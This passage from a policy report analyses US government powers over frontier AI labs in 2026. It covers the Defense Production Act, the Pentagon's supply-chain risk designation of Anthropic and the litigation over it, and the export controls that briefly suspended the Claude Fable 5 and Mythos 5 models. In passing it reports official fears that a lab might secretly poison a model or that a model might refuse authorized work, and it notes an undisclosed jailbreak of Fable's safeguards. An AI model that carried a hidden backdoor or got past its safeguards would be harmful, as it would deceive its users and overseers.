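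Rozenshtein thinks the order still makes it harder for a lab to argue in later disputes that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all, but that it doesn't make every demand lawful. A later president could try to restore the reporting requirement without a new statute, as long as the DPA's information power is in force. A similar order would have required the fictional OpenBrain to report its large training runs instead of leaving disclosure to the company.

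### The threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software even if the company refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use.

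Rozenshtein writes that the Pentagon could have demanded either the existing Claude without the contractual limits or a retrained Claude without Anthropic's built-in safeguards. He thinks the first demand was more likely at issue.

For the first demand, the government could argue that a contract term isn't part of the product, because the model has the same weights and abilities with or without the limits. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer anyone a version without them. Commerce's regulations help Anthropic a little. They let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but Commerce can order the company to accept either kind.

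The dispute is therefore over whether the statute lets a president demand a product that a company doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, say it does. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant that power. Courts may agree with him under the major questions doctrine, under which judges look for clear authorization from Congress before letting the executive branch claim a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used this doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. But he thinks the statute's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government on the contract terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side would win easily.

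The findings about scarcity could be a larger obstacle than the contract terms. Other labs had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. If a court required the findings, the Pentagon would have to explain why those suppliers couldn't meet its needs. It could argue that Claude was better, or that replacing it would take too long. But Hegseth's other threat, to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, would make it awkward to tell a court that the company was indispensable to the military.

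Forced retraining would be much harder to defend. A model with different safeguards looks like a new product, and Anthropic would have to design it. The government could argue that the DPA's text covers this work, because its definition of services includes developing critical technology. The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. That request relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that supports court orders. The DPA would give the government a stronger basis because it expressly allows some compulsion.

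Ordering a lab to retrain its model also raises a free speech question. If a lab's choices about its model's behavior are like an editor's choices, an order to change them could compel the lab to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection went. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers training AI models.

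Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is negligible for a lab, but its executives would care about prison. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply with an order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. The threat of an order could also be enough if the legal uncertainty persuaded the company to give in. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, accused Hegseth of using the law to "extort American companies". They warned that he would destroy the bipartisan support the DPA depends on.

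Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a Title I order that forced a lab to accept a contract, change a model or give up computing power. Ordinary priority ratings are harder to rule out, because agencies issue many of them and don't announce each one.

### Energy for data centers

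The second Trump administration has used the DPA mainly for minerals and energy. In March 2026 an executive order gave the Energy Department Title I authority over contract allocation for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. On 20 April Trump issued five determinations under Title III, covering grid equipment, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid*, 2026).

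These measures could help AI companies by making more electricity available. ENR, a construction trade publication, noted that utilities attribute much of the growth in demand to data centers and industry, and that the determinations didn't name any projects or dollar amounts. On 22 October Trump issued another determination for oil, but that followed a surge in fuel prices and had little to do with AI.

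In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The Biden administration, for example, used it for heat pumps. If the law's definition of national defense can cover heat pumps, a lab would struggle to persuade a judge that it excludes frontier AI.

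### The renewal deadline

Most of the DPA's provisions are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950 but let them lapse in October and November 2025. It has since extended them only for short periods, first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. H.R. 6500, which also funded the government, extended them again to 11 December, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

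Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal by mid-November. The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the law until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. Gary Palmer, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with the same end date, but The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported in late October that the Senate had failed to start debate on the defense bill.

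The Modernization Act would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That might stop a defense secretary from using them in an ordinary contract dispute, but it would do less to restrain a president, who can declare a national emergency himself. Trump's energy determinations in April relied on an emergency he had declared on his first day back in office.

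If the DPA lapses, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that are already rated. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from liability are permanent. So labs could still cooperate under the DPA after a lapse, but a president couldn't issue new allocation orders until Congress renewed the law.

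### Could a president pool the labs' computing power?

In *AI 2027*, the president closes five rivals' AGI projects and moves their computing power to OpenBrain with the companies' consent, which removes most of the legal problems. The rivals could sell their data centers without the DPA, though such a large combination of competitors might still face antitrust objections. A voluntary agreement under Title VII could help with some of the coordination, but lawyers would probably dispute whether it could cover what amounts to a merger.

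If the companies refused, the president would have to rely on allocation. The statute refers to "facilities" and "services", so he could plausibly redirect the use of a data center. But he would have trouble forcing its owner to sell it, since Congress let the requisition power expire. Commerce's regulations also say allocation orders should spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Taking most of five companies' chips to benefit a sixth would be hard to reconcile with those rules. The administration could rewrite the regulations, but a sudden change made for one transaction would invite a lawsuit.

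The president would have a stronger case for giving OpenBrain's contract a high priority rating, as Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in their notes. OpenBrain could then pass the rating on to cloud companies and get their computing power before other customers. This would work less well against a rival that uses all its own chips, because it could say it doesn't rent out computing power. The rating also wouldn't close anyone's AGI project, except by leaving it too few chips.

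A judge would look to *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case. The Court noted that the DPA and another statute let presidents take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he hadn't met those conditions. They had called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947. A resisting lab could similarly argue that Congress chose to let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953.

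The government would answer that Truman acted without a statute, whereas this president would be using one that expressly covers facilities. Under Justice Jackson's framework, that would put the president in the strongest legal position if the court accepted his reading of the statute. The court would have to decide whether the order allocated computing power or was in effect a seizure, whether the president had made the required findings, and whether Congress had clearly authorized something so large. It would also consider compensation, and the nominal payments in *AI 2027* would be hard to defend if the companies hadn't agreed to them.

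Even a quick court ruling might come too late. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and a district judge ruled against him three weeks later. The government kept control during the appeal and lost in the Supreme Court on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Steel mills work much the same after eight weeks of government control, but a lab given several rivals' chips for that long might train a model far ahead of anyone else's, and returning the chips wouldn't remove its lead.

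The companies' best chance would be to have a court suspend the transfer before it happened. Rozenshtein notes that judges can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. But the government would plead an emergency and show the judge secret evidence about China, and judges often defer to such claims. Handing over a working data center takes time and depends on the engineers who run it. If they were slow to help OpenBrain, a judge would have longer to stop the transfer before the chips were of much use.

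## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that would have allowed every lawful use of its Claude models. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from certain government systems and contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. As a result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work, but the administration can't enforce its wider measures against the company.

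### Two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers get. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. She found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

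In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that existing law hadn't been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

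On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act against it, unless it accepted his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

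Trump announced the break at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. He directed every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Nvidia sell to the military and supply Anthropic with cloud services or chips. If the Pentagon had enforced those words literally, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power.

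Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the break, OpenAI announced that it would provide its models for the Pentagon's classified work. It published part of the contract the next day. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI listed limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions, which its spokesperson repeated in September. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons sounded much like Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to run the models from the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and involve staff with security clearances. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon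 added more explicit language on surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's limits largely followed existing law. The published clause on weapons, for example, applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even for uses the law allowed. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The contracts did differ, though he was criticizing a competitor that had just taken over his company's role.

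### Why there were two cases

On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determinations, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." According to Lin, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to 6 March.

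Hegseth used two statutes, and each led to a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the military | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
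| Effect on Anthropic | No role as contractor or subcontractor on the Pentagon's national security systems | No place in Pentagon systems or in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion under the 2018 act to petition the D.C. Circuit. The older statute provides no such petition, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote that the older statute requires no notice to the company and bars all judicial review. Lin reviewed the designation anyway. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

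Both statutes also require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither authorized Hegseth to forbid contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Trump's order had an even weaker legal basis, according to Lawfare. A government-wide exclusion under the 2018 act would have required separate orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after Anthropic had received 30 days' notice and a chance to respond.

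In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the § 3252 designation, contractors could even use it as a tool to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon might forbid that by other means.

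### The California ruling

Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her preliminary injunction restored the situation that existed before the two posts of 27 February, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The government's case depended on the danger of sabotage. In a memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't, because a deployed model is static, the company has no access to it, and an update replaces it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government's lawyers stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could attempt that,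 and that nobody had given a reason to think Anthropic would.

The government also pointed to three incidents, none of which persuaded Lin. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor, but Amodei had confirmed that he had no objection to it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had offered this exception to the limits already under negotiation.

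Lin ruled against the government on several independent grounds:

- *Free speech.* Officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government claimed it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence, but the limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.
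- *Due process.* Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government damaged its reputation and its right to compete for contracts.
- *The statute.* Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms isn't one. Hegseth also hadn't shown that he considered milder measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
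- *Arbitrary decision-making.* Michael wrote his justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and told Amodei two days later that a deal was close.

Anthropic lost one claim that could matter in later disputes. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that a president lacks the power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. She blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliation without due process. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could give the same order for better reasons.

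### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

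On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held this to be manipulation of the product's design and operation, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

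The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) puts it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

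The two courts can both be right about the statutes. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision because the law they were applying doesn't require a bad motive, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode. But the courts disagree outright about why the government acted. They also emphasized different facts. Lin focused on the two contractual limits, which can't make a model refuse anything, while Katsas focused on what Anthropic trains into Claude.

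Every major American lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is "manipulation", the Pentagon could start the same process against any of them. Anthropic made a similar point in its 13 October petition for rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work. But Anthropic also argued in the petition that the majority excused procedural shortfalls as harmless, which makes those requirements a weaker protection.

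On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

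### Who is bound in December 2026

Unless the full D.C. Circuit or a higher court intervenes, the two rulings leave this position in early December:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | May remove Claude and exclude it from new purchases under the 2018 act; may not rely on the § 3252 designation |
| Defense contractors | Must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work where the department requires it; may do other business with Anthropic |
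| Civilian agencies | May buy Claude; Lin's ruling blocks Trump's order to stop using it |
| Anthropic | May keep its two limits and sell to anyone else |

### Veto or punishment

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, so a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support has some unelected power over the armed forces. "Mass surveillance" is also vague enough for the two sides to disagree about it at a bad moment, and a commander can't plan an operation that depends on how a company answers a phone call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty, though he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

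Anthropic's best argument starts from the same point. It did decline, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch. Its supposed veto covered only its own product, and Hegseth said other vendors were ready. If a company risks losing its other customers whenever it rejects a term, it isn't free to reject the term. Punishing a supplier for explaining its refusal also harms the public, because AI companies know things about their models' weaknesses that voters need to hear. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

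The government's argument justifies ending Anthropic's contract. It may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' products for the military, since the Pentagon could otherwise become subject to restrictions it had rejected. It doesn't justify making the housing finance agency stop using Claude, or demanding that a company that sells trucks to the Army not buy a chatbot from Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that last demand.

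### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with fears about the government's measures. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. If all the measures took effect, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

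These are the company's own forecasts, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures after less than a month. The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company by then. The growth does suggest that the insults alone didn't scare customers away. Anthropic still says the designation has cost it billions, but the losses it documented individually are far smaller.

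The Pentagon mostly got the terms it wanted from other labs, judging by the "lawful operational use" it announced for its classified networks in May. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment without formal findings. A smaller lab that depends more on federal work might therefore give in sooner than Anthropic.

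### If OpenBrain had refused

Unlike OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, Anthropic gave up the president's favor rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, but officials soon came back to the company. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced a program to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems. Ten days later, Amodei and the White House discussed ways to collaborate. Around the same time, the Pentagon's National Security Agency reportedly began to deploy Mythos. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic more easily because the Pentagon had several suppliers, but other officials still wanted the company's best model.

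OpenBrain would have found it harder to fight. Its most important models are secret, so it couldn't easily explain its objections to the public or a judge. Anthropic could use the administration's posts as evidence. Trump called the company a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance, and Lin relied on those words in finding that the government had retaliated. A lab would have a much weaker case against a more careful administration that kept its reasons to itself, completed the paperwork first and used only the 2018 act.

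## Can the government hold back or withdraw a model?

In June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court over military use of Claude, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict the company's two newest models so tightly that every customer lost access. The controls lasted 18 days. Shortly before they ended, OpenAI limited its own new model to about 20 customers at the administration's request. No federal statute requires AI companies to get approval before releasing a model. In August, officials completed a voluntary review scheme but chose not to publish it.

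### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. By June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of flaws. Defenders can use such a model to repair software before anyone attacks it, but attackers could use it to break in first. Anthropic therefore gave only a few organizations access.

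The preview changed attitudes in Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened people but conceded that the warning had some truth in it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

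The Commerce Department announced in May that the government would test new models before release, but CAISI still couldn't postpone a launch. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the announcement a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. CAISI's predecessor had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that now agreed to similar access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

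The White House was also preparing an executive order. The original draft required a 90-day review, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, which relays press reports that the White House hasn't confirmed. According to those reports, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for 14 days instead, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he called off the signing in May. Ninety days would have been a heavy burden for a company in a close race. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

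### How the order works

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a multi-step review process.

The agencies first design a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities matter for this label, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen wouldn't qualify on that ground. Commerce, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

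A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners normally get a model before the public does, so officials could see it well over a month before ordinary users. News reports often incorrectly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

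Under the framework, the developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners get early access. Anthropic had chosen the first users of Mythos Preview on its own. Partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

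A lab can decline all of this without penalty, and the order has no provision for bad test results. It also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Agencies therefore can't use the order as the legal basis for a licensing system, but a later clause expressly preserves the powers they already have. One of these was Commerce's power to require export licenses, which it used against Anthropic ten days later.

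In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden told clients early on that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. It said developers should consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology for the general public, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to selected users. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

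At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, effective immediately, to get a license before letting any foreign person use either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to the title of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Willful export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

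Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A website can estimate a visitor's location, but that doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and warned that developers and their customers might now need ways to check who their users are.

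According to Freifeld's Reuters report on the letter, Lutnick's stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He gave no details. Anthropic understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and said the government had described it only verbally. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had done research on Fable's safeguards that became part of the dispute.

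A nationality ban is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak too. Commerce may have chosen the ban because export law was the quickest way to act. The department had no general power to recall software with weak safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier labs. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

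Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but an outside expert agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that it showed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He also said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action.

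The government's best defense is that officials had to decide quickly about Fable, which was related to a product that Anthropic had, less than three months earlier, considered too dangerous to release. The main difference between the two was Fable's safeguards. If officials had evidence that those safeguards were failing, a suspension of a few days to examine it would have been justified, because it could have prevented irreversible attacks. The argument for keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks is weaker, unless officials had better evidence than they gave Anthropic.

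### When access counts as an export

American export law restricts sharing some technical knowledge with foreigners even inside the country. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to a visiting Chinese engineer, Commerce treats this as an export to China, called a *deemed export*, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Permanent residents and refugees generally don't count as foreign persons under the rule.

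Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce can require a license from one company without first publishing a rule. Commerce had sent Nvidia a letter of this kind about its AI chips in 2022. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick cited two provisions:

- *15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)*, a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach foreign military intelligence users.
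- *50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)*, part of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Both provisions presuppose an export. When a user in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only text reaches France. It is unsettled whether the company has then exported anything, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

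Commerce could argue that remote access amounts to a transfer because it gives a foreigner most of the model's value. A foreign intelligence service, for example, doesn't need its own copy to find software flaws. But Commerce had long advised cloud companies that letting foreigners run software on an American server isn't an export of the software if they can't download it. In 2024 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Commerce could instead argue that the model's answers are the export, but most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled technology.

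The government's case is stronger for foreign employees who can access the weights, since they could copy the model itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described extending the controls to both models and access to them as unprecedented.

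In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires before controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

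A lab would struggle to get a judge to settle these questions, because Congress exempted export-control decisions under the 2018 statute from the usual law for challenging agencies, the one Anthropic had used against the Pentagon. A lab could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended without a ruling on whether they were lawful.

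### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials online almost every day, and senior staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. He didn't mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The more dangerous model therefore came back first, which makes some sense because Anthropic could check each of the few organizations using it.

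Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had made security commitments in exchange. These included proactively finding and addressing security risks and cooperating with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. On X, Lutnick described the talks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). That goal is much broader than fixing one jailbreak, and he didn't say how a company could tell when it had done enough.

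### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Anthropic partly regained Mythos. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the company to release the model in stages and would approve access customer by customer. Two days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the release with Lutnick. OpenAI didn't name the roughly 20 approved customers.

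OpenAI had not received a directive like Anthropic's, and it said Sol didn't cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It complied but said that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default". It expected to release the model more widely within weeks. The voluntary framework wasn't ready, so officials were choosing customers without any rules for doing so. Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use a new model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

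The request may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases because the model's abilities had increased so much and the company couldn't foresee every risk. A cautious lab might have phased the release without being asked, but it probably wouldn't have let the Commerce Department approve its customers.

### A framework nobody can read

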